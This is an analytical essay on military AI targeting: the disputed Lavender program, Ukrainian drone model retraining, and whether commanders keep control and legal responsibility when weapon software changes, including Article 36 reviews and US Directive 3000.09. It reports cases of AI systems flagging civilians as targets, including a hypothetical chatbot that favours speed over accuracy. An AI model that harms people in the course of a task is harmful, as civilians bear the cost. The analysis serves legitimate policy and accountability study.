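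Some of the dispute is about whether people followed the IDF's procedures in October 2023, which the IDF's description of those procedures can't settle. A directive can require an independent check in every case while officers under pressure do something else. But the IDF's denial of any predictive system directly contradicts the other side's account, and that denial looks weak. One of the IDF's own officers had described a tool that finds unknown militants by rating people, and Human Rights Watch linked that tool to Lavender on technical grounds. Neither IDF statement addresses scores, thresholds or the choice of training data.

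### What has come out since 2024

A Washington Post investigation from late 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, supports parts of Abraham's account with its own interviews. Three people described Lavender's scores to the Post. Two said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

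The Post's sources also said that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related program that proposes buildings and other sites. B.'s figure of 20 seconds may therefore describe one unit, or one type of junior target, rather than the whole army.

Senior commanders seem to have known less than analysts about where a target came from. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithms from human sources. A commander who couldn't tell which targets came from software would have had trouble noticing that somebody had changed it. The Post found evidence of internal audits, but these concerned tools for processing Arabic, which missed slang and were less accurate than a human officer.

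In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* presented testimony from 24 soldiers. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), explain in *‘NAZA’* that they concealed the soldiers' identities and had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the film is only partly new evidence. The IDF responded that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the IDF later issued a detailed rebuttal and again denied letting AI select targets.

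Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock published a paper in June 2026 arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. Rehak credits journalists for much of what is known about the program's data, so the paper adds more to the legal argument than to the evidence on the disputed facts.

The evidence for the claims about Lavender varies in strength. It is close to established that Israeli intelligence had a tool that scored people and used a threshold. Sources for two separate investigations said that officers relaxed the checks on its results. The evidence that the threshold was lowered comes mainly from B., and the evidence that the labels were loose comes mainly from one person close to the training team. Human Rights Watch could say little about who made these changes, only that officers reportedly set the threshold. One of Abraham's sources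 gave an account suggesting that such decisions could be made low in the hierarchy. That officer, acting alone, added about 1,200 people to a program that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had dropped.

### Ukrainian and Russian drones

Ukrainian developers talk openly about changing their recognition models, because quick changes are a selling point. For both the camouflage patch of 2022 and the upgrades to the Zvook microphones, developers retrained their models because Russia had changed its equipment. These updates followed no regular schedule, and the interval between updates depends largely on what Russia does.

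The training data comes largely from the front, where combat drones mainly look for military equipment. A collection like the one at Avengers AI Labs probably has far more examples of Russian armour than of farm vehicles, which would make it better for training a model to find tanks under netting than for testing whether the model mistakes tractors for targets.

In the camouflage case, soldiers and volunteer programmers made the change together, so at least some of the drones' users knew about it. It is unclear who approved the release or whether anyone repeated the earlier tests. West and colleagues warn about improvised updates that bypass quality control, which suggests that approval and testing varied from team to team. The Avengers team built separate test images, which suggests more regular checking but doesn't show who could stop a bad version from going out.

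The best-known performance figure comes from a 2025 CSIS study, which reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This large gain explains why armies want the software. But the figure covers drones that can finish an approach without constant manual control or a stable radio link. It doesn't measure how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, or compare one version of a model with the next. The hit rate is the most important number when a pilot picks the target and the software follows it, but error rates and version comparisons matter more when the drone picks its own target.

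Russia may already use drones of that second kind, if the 2025 reports about its swarm drones are right. *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (AFP, published by Gulf News, 2026) also mentions analysts who have noted Russia's use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Little public information exists about how often Russian developers retrain these models, what data they use, or who approves a release.

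### The 2026 war with Iran

The evidence from the 2026 US and Israeli war against Iran is even more limited. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day inside Iran, an example, he said, of the expanding use of AI to generate targets. The Gulf News article also mentions analysts' reports that the United States used autonomous weapons in its attacks.

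A thousand targets a day is very fast. Ben Daniel cites the Israeli army's count of 15,000 targets in the first 35 days in Gaza, or about 430 a day. But speed alone does not prove that people stopped checking. At three minutes each, the low end of the Post's range for Israeli analysts, vetting 1,000 targets takes 50 hours, which a small team could finish in a day. At five hours each, it takes 5,000 hours, and finishing in a day would take more than 600 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Rickli's figure does not show how many of the targets came from software, how many had been on file for years, or how long anyone spent on them.

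It also gives no sign that anybody changed the targeting software during the war. The clearest public account of a wartime change is still Rear Admiral Dickinson's, about the update for US Navy ships. He at least named the office that handled the change and mentioned automated testing. But he was describing ships' defences, so his account doesn't apply to the choice of targets on land in Iran.

### Evidence from decision support

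Most of this evidence comes from people with a reason to talk. Abraham's sources included officers troubled by what they had done and some who defended it, while Ukrainian developers and American officials want to show how quickly they can adapt. Routine successes and secret failures are much less likely to become public. The cases therefore can't show how often armed forces change targeting software, or how often a change makes the software worse.

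Lavender is also a poor source of error rates for weapons, because it rated people from phone records and social ties, whereas a loitering munition compares shapes and heat in a few seconds. It is relevant because of how officers behaved. They reportedly wanted more targets, lowered the threshold to get them, and had a reassuring accuracy figure from before the change. The same could happen with software that uses other kinds of data. An analyst still had to approve each name from Lavender, even if the approval took 20 seconds, but an autonomous weapon would apply a lower threshold without anyone approving each target.

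The IDF could resolve much of the dispute by releasing a dated record of Lavender's thresholds, the definition of "operative" that the training team used, and the results of any sample checks after the first. If it kept no such record, its commanders would have trouble working out which version of the list a given strike relied on.

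## Can people control and answer for a weapon whose logic changes?

A commander who can't tell which version of the software a strike relied on will have trouble explaining the strike. A sceptic about adjustable weapons would go further and argue that this commander never controlled the weapon. The argument has four steps:

1. To control a weapon, people must be able to foresee its effects.
2. Their foresight rests on evidence, such as tests and experience, about a particular version of the weapon.
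3. A change to the decision logic takes the weapon outside that evidence.
4. People therefore lose control when the logic changes, and regain it only when somebody renews the evidence.

### Does control require foresight?

People control many things they can't predict. A cyclist corrects each wobble as it comes, and an operator who watches a munition and can call it off might control it in the same way. But the operator has to notice that something is wrong and have time to correct it. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, casts doubt on whether people can do this reliably. People tend to trust a computer's answer and not look for information against it, and guns like the Phalanx detect, evaluate and respond within seconds. When a weapon is that fast, or out of radio contact, its user can rely only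 on predicting what it will do.

That foresight need not be complete. An artillery officer can't say where each shell will land but knows roughly how widely the shells scatter. Hua endorses a test proposed by the lawyer Alan Schuller, under which a weapon's compliance with humanitarian law must be reasonably predictable but the rest of its behaviour need not be. A munition that took an unexpected route to a tank could pass, but one that might attack tractors could not. The demand for foresight seems right in this moderate form.

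### How much evidence survives a change?

Old test evidence can remain useful after a change. Suppose an officer raises the munition's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. Every object that scores above 0.95 also scores above 0.90, so nothing that was safe before becomes a target. The old tests still give an upper limit on how often the munition will mistake a given vehicle for a tank. But a munition that now ignores a tank scoring 0.93 will keep circling, and may later find a tractor that scores 0.96. Under the old setting, it would already have struck the tank.

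Retraining offers no such guarantee. Suppose the old model wrongly flagged 0.1% of civilian vehicles, and the new one gives a different answer on 0.5% of them. Because the old model was right about nearly all of these vehicles, most of the changed answers must be new mistakes. If the new model corrects all the old errors, it still wrongly flags another 0.4% of the vehicles. If it corrects none, it adds 0.5% to the old 0.1%, for a total of 0.6%. It is therefore four to six times as likely as the old model to flag a civilian vehicle.

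Evidence about a weapon can also stop being valid when the software stays the same, as it did when harvest traffic filled the roads. The evidence must apply to the weapon in its present surroundings, so a change to either can invalidate it.

A commander also does not always need new tests to regain control. The supplier in the tractor case may have had results that showed the problem, and if so, a phone call could have been enough. A commander who knows that the evidence is out of date can also control the weapon by refusing to launch it. So a more careful sceptic would say that after a change, people should no longer rely on old results for any behaviour the change could have affected. This is a serious restriction on retrained models, and a worse one for software that learns in use, because there may never be a settled version to gather evidence about.

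### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), asks who should answer for a machine that has learned to do something nobody predicted. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. The operating manual for an ordinary machine passes control from its maker to its user by setting out what the machine will do in normal use. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is solely responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

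A machine that learns in use has no such manual. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it, because the lift had adjusted its own program to the building's traffic. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designers must permit them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what they do.

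The manual argument works well when an update installs a fixed model. In the tractor case, the supplier installed a new model while the army was still relying on a description of the old one, so much of the responsibility goes back to the supplier. If the supplier had warned the commander about tractors and the commander had approved the model anyway, the responsibility would have moved to the commander. The argument works less well when a munition changes itself, because nobody can write the new description in time.

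Even then, the gap is easier to avoid with weapons than with lifts. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. More generally, he argues that society can't do without learning machines for tasks such as medical diagnosis. An army, by contrast, can usually choose a munition with a fixed model or decide not to attack, so it can answer for the choice to release one that learns.

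Philosophers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) classes Matthias as a "fatalist", someone who thinks the gap can't be closed, and contrasts him with "deflationists", who expect existing institutions to handle it. The label is a little unfair, since Matthias ends by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation to address the gap.

### Tracking and tracing

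*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for control, tracking and tracing. Both come from philosophical work on free will.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, a weapon would detect any children at the target and hold fire, and would not report children who weren't there. The condition covers what the weapon would do in many different circumstances, so a good record doesn't prove that the weapon meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background, and so did well only until somebody showed it a husky in the snow.

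Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. All of them may mean well, but none meets both requirements.

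A commander's approval of a new recognition model makes no difference to tracking, which depends on whether the model can tell tanks from loaded tractors. Approval can satisfy tracing, but only if the commander knows what the new model does. A commander who just signs off a page of release notes has accepted blame for a model they don't understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of things a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off at once and how well its software resists tampering. An update can reopen any of these questions, and some Ukrainian teams retrain their models within days. Still, an approved model stays the same long enough for engineers to study it and explain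 it to a commander, so it can meet both conditions.

A change the system makes itself is harder to reconcile with tracking and tracing. It might improve tracking, for example if a munition learned to tell tractors from tanks. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and nobody can demonstrate that about a version that is an hour old. Tracing depends on how much the learning process can alter. If the software can adjust only to changes in daylight, an engineer may understand every version it could become. If it can learn new kinds of target, the engineer knows little more than that the system could go badly wrong.

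The people who release such a weapon may still deserve blame. A drunk driver has lost control by the time of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, a commander who launches a munition without anyone knowing what it will learn to attack can answer for the weapon without controlling it. This would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify a culprit afterwards.

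### Blame and criminal guilt

Someone who deserves blame may still be impossible to convict, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a "mens rea gap", after the legal term for a guilty state of mind, because a weapon can carry out an attack but can't form criminal intent. A prosecutor might turn to the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, because Article 28 covers commanders who should have known about their subordinates' crimes. According to the paper, the leading authority goes against this approach, because knowing what a system could do is not enough. A fast weapon may also cause harm before its commander has any warning.

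A commander who had read that a new model mistakes tractors for tanks would therefore be easier to prosecute than one who released a learning munition with only a vague idea of the danger. This gives commanders a bad incentive not to ask how a weapon might fail.

A state can be held responsible even when no individual can, since its armed forces act on its behalf. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", under which states would be responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons because no individual has the required intent. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation can't replace punishment because a criminal trial, unlike a payment, condemns an act on behalf of the whole international community.

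### Software as a human decision

The most direct reply to the sceptic is that a machine never takes control. The 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog that treats writing a weapon's learning process as a form of control argues that every autonomous weapon is a computer running instructions that people wrote. An army deciding whether to use one is choosing between a decision that somebody makes live and a decision process that somebody specified earlier.

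The reply is right that the munition contains no rival commander, but it doesn't settle which people are in control. The officers in the tractor case thought they were carrying out the army's decision about what counts as a tank, but the weapon applied the supplier's newer decision. People made both decisions, but the officers knew only about the army's. The reply is harder to sustain for learned weights, because people write the training program and choose the images, but nobody decides that a ragged outline should count towards being a tank.

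The post also says that armies should use autonomous systems only to the extent that someone can show they will operate within the commander's intent and the law. This condition brings it close to the sceptic's position. A demonstration with the old model doesn't show that the new one will operate within those limits.

### Control shared among many people

Another reply is that the sceptic is looking for control in too few places. In the Just Security article, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco describes control as a chain of judgements by developers, commanders and operators over the weapon's whole life. Tactical commanders oversee updates, the testing of deployed systems and, where necessary, legal reviews of substantially altered ones. Operators authorise updates and adjustments. Trabucco thinks operators may have the least control of the three groups, although people in public debates treat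 them as the main safeguard.

In her view, commanders need a thorough understanding of the risks, and experts can provide the rest. Commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet. This is a sensible answer to the worry that nobody can understand a neural network's weights, because a commander needs to know that the new model confuses tractors with tanks, and how often, but not why.

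But shared control depends on people passing on information. In the tractor case, the engineers, lawyers, supplier and officers could each say they had done their part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would add that users must check that a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible. A supplier who replaces a model without telling anyone fails in the designer's duty and makes the user's duty very hard to fulfil. One way to meet the tracing condition would be to name a person for each version who receives its test results and accepts responsibility for releasing it.

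### Soldiers learn too

Commanders already send out soldiers whose judgment changes with experience. A soldier may come back from a month at the front with new habits and a different idea of what an ambush looks like, and the army doesn't retest all of that soldier's judgment before the next patrol. If commanders can control soldiers who learn, they may also be able to control weapons that learn.

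Matthias provides some support for the comparison by noting that people can't inspect one another's knowledge and intentions, so they rely on examinations, psychological tests and observation, much as engineers do with a neural network. The comparison does show that change alone doesn't end command.

It is weaker on what makes command over people work. A soldier can question an order, report a doubt and stand trial. A soldier's mistakes are also fairly familiar to other people. Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, mention image recognition systems that researchers tricked into identifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A sergeant who teaches recruits to spot tanks under netting need not worry that they will start shooting at tractors. And when a soldier learns the wrong lesson, only that soldier is affected, whereas an update can put the same error into every munition in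 the army on the same day.

### When more control does harm

Hua questions whether more human control is always desirable. In one example, a learning weapon selects target X, and the strike would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, which looks more lawful because it resembles familiar cases. Hua writes that Y causes fewer than ten casualties, but this must be a slip, since the example is meant to show the supervisor making things worse. Hua argues that in such a case the duty to spare civilians would require the army to insulate the weapon from human control.

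Hua reports that the legal scholar Peter Margulies is more cautious. Margulies argues that people must be able to intervene, but need not do so if the weapon could do the job at least as well. Hua thinks even this goes too far, and would add to Schuller's test a duty to make the weapon as likely as feasible to comply with the law.

There is some tension in demanding predictability from machines that Hua, quoting the ICRC, calls unpredictable "by definition". One way to resolve it is to distinguish predicting a machine's results from predicting its methods. People can predict that AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, will beat a human even though they can't predict its next move. Their confidence comes from a long record of games with clear winners. A weapon that learns in war has no comparable record of whom it killed and whether it should have killed them.

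Hua's argument is therefore a sound case against needless interference, but it doesn't resolve the sceptic's objection. Before an army removes the supervisor, it has to know that the weapon chooses better than people do. It can only know this about a version it has evidence for, so that evidence matters more as people intervene less.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop the word "control". They think it implies micromanagement, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system and fails when the enemy jams the radio link. Their model is mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the goal.

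They illustrate it with an invented ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves this once contact returns.

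The story shows why soldiers might want such a machine, but it is more worrying if the vehicle is a loitering munition and the limit is the edge of the area where it may strike, because a lawyer may have approved the munition only because of that limit. Hepworth and colleagues do want firm limits. They also accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines, since a vehicle can't return its commander's confidence.

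Hepworth and colleagues also say that this approach shapes the machine's decisions with constraints and preferences instead of trying to predict what it will do, which may be impossible. This avoids the sceptic's demand for detailed foresight only if the constraints still hold after the software changes. In their example, the army trains, evaluates and certifies the vehicle in the months before the operation, and the vehicle reviews its performance after the mission to help optimise its systems. If it changes its own decision logic in the process, the certificate describes the earlier version, and the next commander will need a reason to think that it also applies to the new one.

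### Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded model

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a person must be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and must make the decisions that affect human life, because a machine is not a moral agent. In their view, how closely a person must be involved depends on the weapon and its use.

"If-then" rules would set the level of human control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, a weapon that only defends against objects such as missiles, in a well-structured setting, may select and engage targets while a person supervises and can override it. A weapon that attacks targets people chose during planning could need a person to confirm that nothing relevant has changed and approve the strike. States would have to agree internationally on each of these exceptions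 to the model's strict default. The model rules out full autonomy after activation unless the time and area are so narrow that the operator really chooses the target.

A software change can move a weapon in either direction on this scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that an early version of Brimstone, a British missile, could only find its own targets, which didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. An update that adds learned decision-making moves a weapon the other way, so it would then need closer human involvement.

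The model usefully ties the level of human control to features that an update can alter, so a change in those features would also change the level required. It is harder to apply to fast defensive guns. People are allowed to only supervise these guns because the guns must act quickly, but if such a gun also learned in use, the model would push towards a person choosing each target, and there is no time for that. The consistent answer would be to keep online learning out of those guns. A high level of control also doesn't guarantee a careful choice. Lavender left the decision to a person, who spent 20 seconds on it, by one officer's account.

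### An objection to weapons that obey the law

All these replies assume that the problem is a weapon that might strike the wrong target. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow humanitarian law better than people do. The law permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. They cite George Orwell, who had an enemy soldier in view during the Spanish Civil War and didn't shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. Orwell could lawfully have fired, and an autonomous weapon would have had no reason not to.

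They fear that such weapons would routinely kill every lawful target, even though the law permits such killing without requiring it. They also connect the freedom not to fire with the dignity of both the person who might fire and the person who might hope to be spared. They therefore define meaningful human control narrowly, as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. Neither retesting the weapon after an update nor promising never to update it would address this objection.

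The dignity objection is strongest against weapons that search for a long time and weakest against those that strike soon after launch. An artillery shell in flight will also kill a man with his trousers down, yet most people don't consider artillery an affront to dignity. The gunner decided to fire at that place at that moment and could have decided otherwise, whereas nobody makes a decision about the person found by a munition that circles for hours.

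Shany and Shereshevsky allow two exceptions. Autonomous weapons might reduce suffering so much that the benefit outweighs the loss of choice. Their argument would also be weaker if engineers could build a weapon that sometimes held its fire as a person might, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. Even then, someone would have programmed that restraint in advance, and a later update could remove it.

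## When must a changed weapon be reviewed again?

In the tractor case, the army's lawyers reviewed a munition, and seven months later a unit launched one with a different recognition model. Whether the munition needed another review depends on whether the new model made it a new weapon. The treaty that obliges most states to review new weapons doesn't define "new".

### What an Article 36 review covers

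Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes the main steps. Reviewers first check for a specific ban, such as the one on chemical weapons. If they find none, they apply general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to imagine every misuse.

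A reviewer can also approve a weapon with restrictions on its use. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist for using it only in conditions it can handle.

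States may choose who conducts the reviews. Some have standing committees, but a single defence ministry official with the legal expertise would be enough. Reviewers need to understand test results but don't have to be engineers, so in practice they depend on technical experts, who may work for the supplier. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another state's findings.

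More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The true number may be higher, because states usually keep reviews secret. Still, many states may never have reviewed a weapon at all, so they are unlikely to review one again after it is changed. The United States and Israel review weapons even though they are not parties. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states that never joined the treaty. Buchan argues that every state has a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them, because every state must respect humanitarian law and ensure that others respect it.

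Decision-support systems may need review too. Buchan counts Lavender as a "means" of warfare because it directly affects an army's ability to attack, even though people make the final decision. On that view, lowering Lavender's threshold raises the same question about whether a new review is needed as replacing the munition's model does. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a targeting program that isn't an integral part of a weapon could go unreviewed there.

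### A review of one version

All four stages named in Article 36 come before a weapon is in use. This works for an artillery shell, because the shells soldiers fire are the same as those the lawyers reviewed. Pump Court Chambers, a British set of barristers that advises defence manufacturers, writes that such reviews had "a natural finish line". Software updates remove that finish line because they can change a weapon after its review.

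An update can invalidate the conditions attached to a weapon's approval as well as the approval itself. If engineers retrain the machine-gun vehicle to see better in rain, it may get worse at recognising people in low sun. The commander's checklist still recommends using the vehicle in good weather, but that advice is based on tests of the old version.

### When does a change make a weapon new?

States and lawyers broadly agree that some changes call for another review, but disagree about which ones. Buchan quotes a British statement that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Buchan also quotes an Australian guide that extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including in service. The Geneva draft refers to "significant" modifications. Buchan prefers to ask whether the change is material, and rejects the idea that AI weapons need continuous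 review.

Four tests recur in these discussions. A new review might follow any change to how the weapon selects or engages targets, a significant effect on its performance, a new class of target, or a move to new surroundings. Three changes to the loitering munition show how differently these tests work:

- A bug fix. The munition has been reading the edge of its permitted area 200 metres too far north, and new code corrects this.
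- Retraining. The enemy introduces a new troop carrier, and engineers teach the model to recognise it.
- A lowered threshold. An officer changes the setting from 0.90 to 0.85 to miss fewer tanks.

| Test | Bug fix | Retraining | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to selecting or engaging targets | Review | Review | Review |
| Significant effect on performance | Probably no review | Depends on test results | Depends on test results |
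| New class of target | No review | Depends on how the approval describes the targets | No review |
| New surroundings | No review | No review | No review |

Pump Court Chambers comes closest to the broadest test, writing that an update to how a system selects or engages targets "can make the system new in every sense that matters legally". The test is easy to apply because nobody has to measure anything first, and it would have caught the new model in the tractor case. But it would also delay the bug fix, which only makes the munition behave as its lawyers thought it did. Until the fix was approved, the munitions in service would keep striking up to 200 metres outside their area, unless the army grounded them. A team that retrains its model every week would also need about 50 reviews a year for one weapon. Lawyers with that workload might start approving updates as quickly as one Israeli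 officer said he approved names from Lavender.

Using performance to decide focuses reviews on the changes that matter, but someone has to test each new version to find out whether it needs a review. The result also depends on what "performance" means. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the looser threshold found somewhat more of the military vehicles but wrongly flagged about ten times as many civilian ones. An army that measured only the share of targets found would see no reason for a new legal review.

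Buchan's examples of material and immaterial changes are easy cases. Software that defends a state's own networks needs a review if programmers modify it to attack enemy networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. Retraining falls between the two, and Buchan would decide such cases individually.

A lawyer can apply a test based on the class of target by reading the approval. But this test is also the easiest to satisfy while making the weapon more dangerous. Neither the lowered threshold nor the replacement model in the tractor case would trigger a new review, because the official target was "tanks" throughout. A test based on surroundings would catch none of the three changes, but it is the only one of the four tests that would catch a move from forest to desert with the software unchanged.

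An army could combine them by running a quick check after any change to the targeting logic, then a full review if the new version wrongly flagged more civilian objects than the old one, or if the targets or surroundings were new. The bug fix would then take only hours to clear, while the lowered threshold would go to the lawyers for a full review.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy combines several of these tests. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets separate requirements for testing, legal review and approval by senior officials. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it.

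Testing is required for the widest range of changes. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible and must identify any new "operating states". The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new or revised state. If an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may have to repeat its operational tests. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require more testing.

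The directive never mentions machine learning by name. Retraining is clearly a "further change", so some testing must follow, but it is less clear whether a retrained model creates a new operating state. The directive defines a state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which seems loose enough for two readings. If it means modes such as searching, tracking and attacking, the new model in the tractor case created no new state, but if it includes the learned weights, every retraining creates one.

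The directive also encourages changes to a weapon's decision logic. Testers must confirm that its autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that engineers could reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The armed services must ensure that lawyers review any intended "modification" of an autonomous weapon, and this requirement sets no minimum size for the change. The Army applies a narrower rule to changes that soldiers make themselves. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the original legal opinion becomes invalid when soldiers substantially change a fielded system's intended use or anticipated effects.

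Senior approval is the most demanding requirement. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A modified version must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon and the difference puts it outside the scope of the earlier approval. That scope depends on how broadly officials wrote the approval. If they approved a munition for "armoured vehicles, with regular retraining", the supplier could replace the model many times without returning to them. If they approved one numbered version for three types of tank, almost any new model would need fresh approval.

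Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including those that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks such as missile strikes. Regional commanders must make sure that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without approval. Under this policy, an officer could not lawfully switch off the setting that makes a munition wait for a person to choose its target and then keep using it without senior approval.

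The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the testing of later changes or the services' separate duty to arrange legal reviews. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* contains statutory text on giving notice of such waivers, which would make them harder to use quietly.

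These rules may not last long. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to American policy.

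In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that June, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego asked what the department would do to reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. Pressure for speed continued into the autumn. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports on a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones.

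### When the weapon stays the same but the evidence changes

Most rules on repeat reviews require one when the weapon or its use changes. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, an Asser Institute paper (Kwik, 2025), describes two invented cases in which neither changes. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, causes errors in the recognition model. The army had tested the drones on regional dress, but not from that angle. In the other, officers under pressure type urgent-sounding questions into a chatbot that helps them analyse targets. The urgent wording leads the chatbot to favour speed over accuracy, and many of the targets the officers approve turn out to be civilian.

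Both faults were there when the lawyers approved the systems. People learned of them only later, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification would never apply. Kwik mentions a Belgian rule that would do better, because it requires a new evaluation when relevant new information becomes available.

Kwik proposes treating every approval as provisional. The armed force would keep collecting data from deployments, without waiting for complaints, and lawyers would revise their assessment as soon as the data gave them reason to. They would probably withdraw approval from the chatbot, since a system that reacts to its users' moods could fail in other ways too. The drones might stay approved, but with a ban on using them where people wear clothing with the troublesome patterns.

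This approach is attractive because it deals with mistakes no test found. In the drone case, several platoons had similar incidents. Each might have dismissed its own as bad luck, but someone who saw all the reports could have noticed the pattern. This approach would also help with the machinery on the roads at harvest time, if somebody recorded the rise in wrong flags.

It is expensive, though, because a state would need permanent monitoring, a way of getting data back from the front, and lawyers and engineers to keep reopening past reviews. Kwik accepts that this would burden poorer states, that Article 36 doesn't clearly require reviews after adoption, and that a formal review would probably take longer than the month in which the drones were killing people. Kwik therefore adds a faster process for people involved in deploying the systems.

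Approving a weapon provisionally is also uncomfortable because civilians may die in producing the evidence against it. Kwik acknowledges this tension and argues that reviewers can only ever form a reasonable belief from the information they have. That seems right, and it supports learning from mistakes after careful testing, but an army in a hurry could use it as a reason to test less. The approach also relies on armies finding out whom they hit, which is hard with a loitering munition because it destroys its own camera when it strikes.

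### Who should review a change made at the front?

In the Lieber Institute article, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough raise the opposite worry, that reviews already take too long. They recount a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks, and engineers update the software. The enemy then tries something else. Armies in such a contest may need updates within hours, but one central office, the Army's National Security Law Division, normally conducts the legal reviews, an arrangement McKee and Colclough call a single point of failure.

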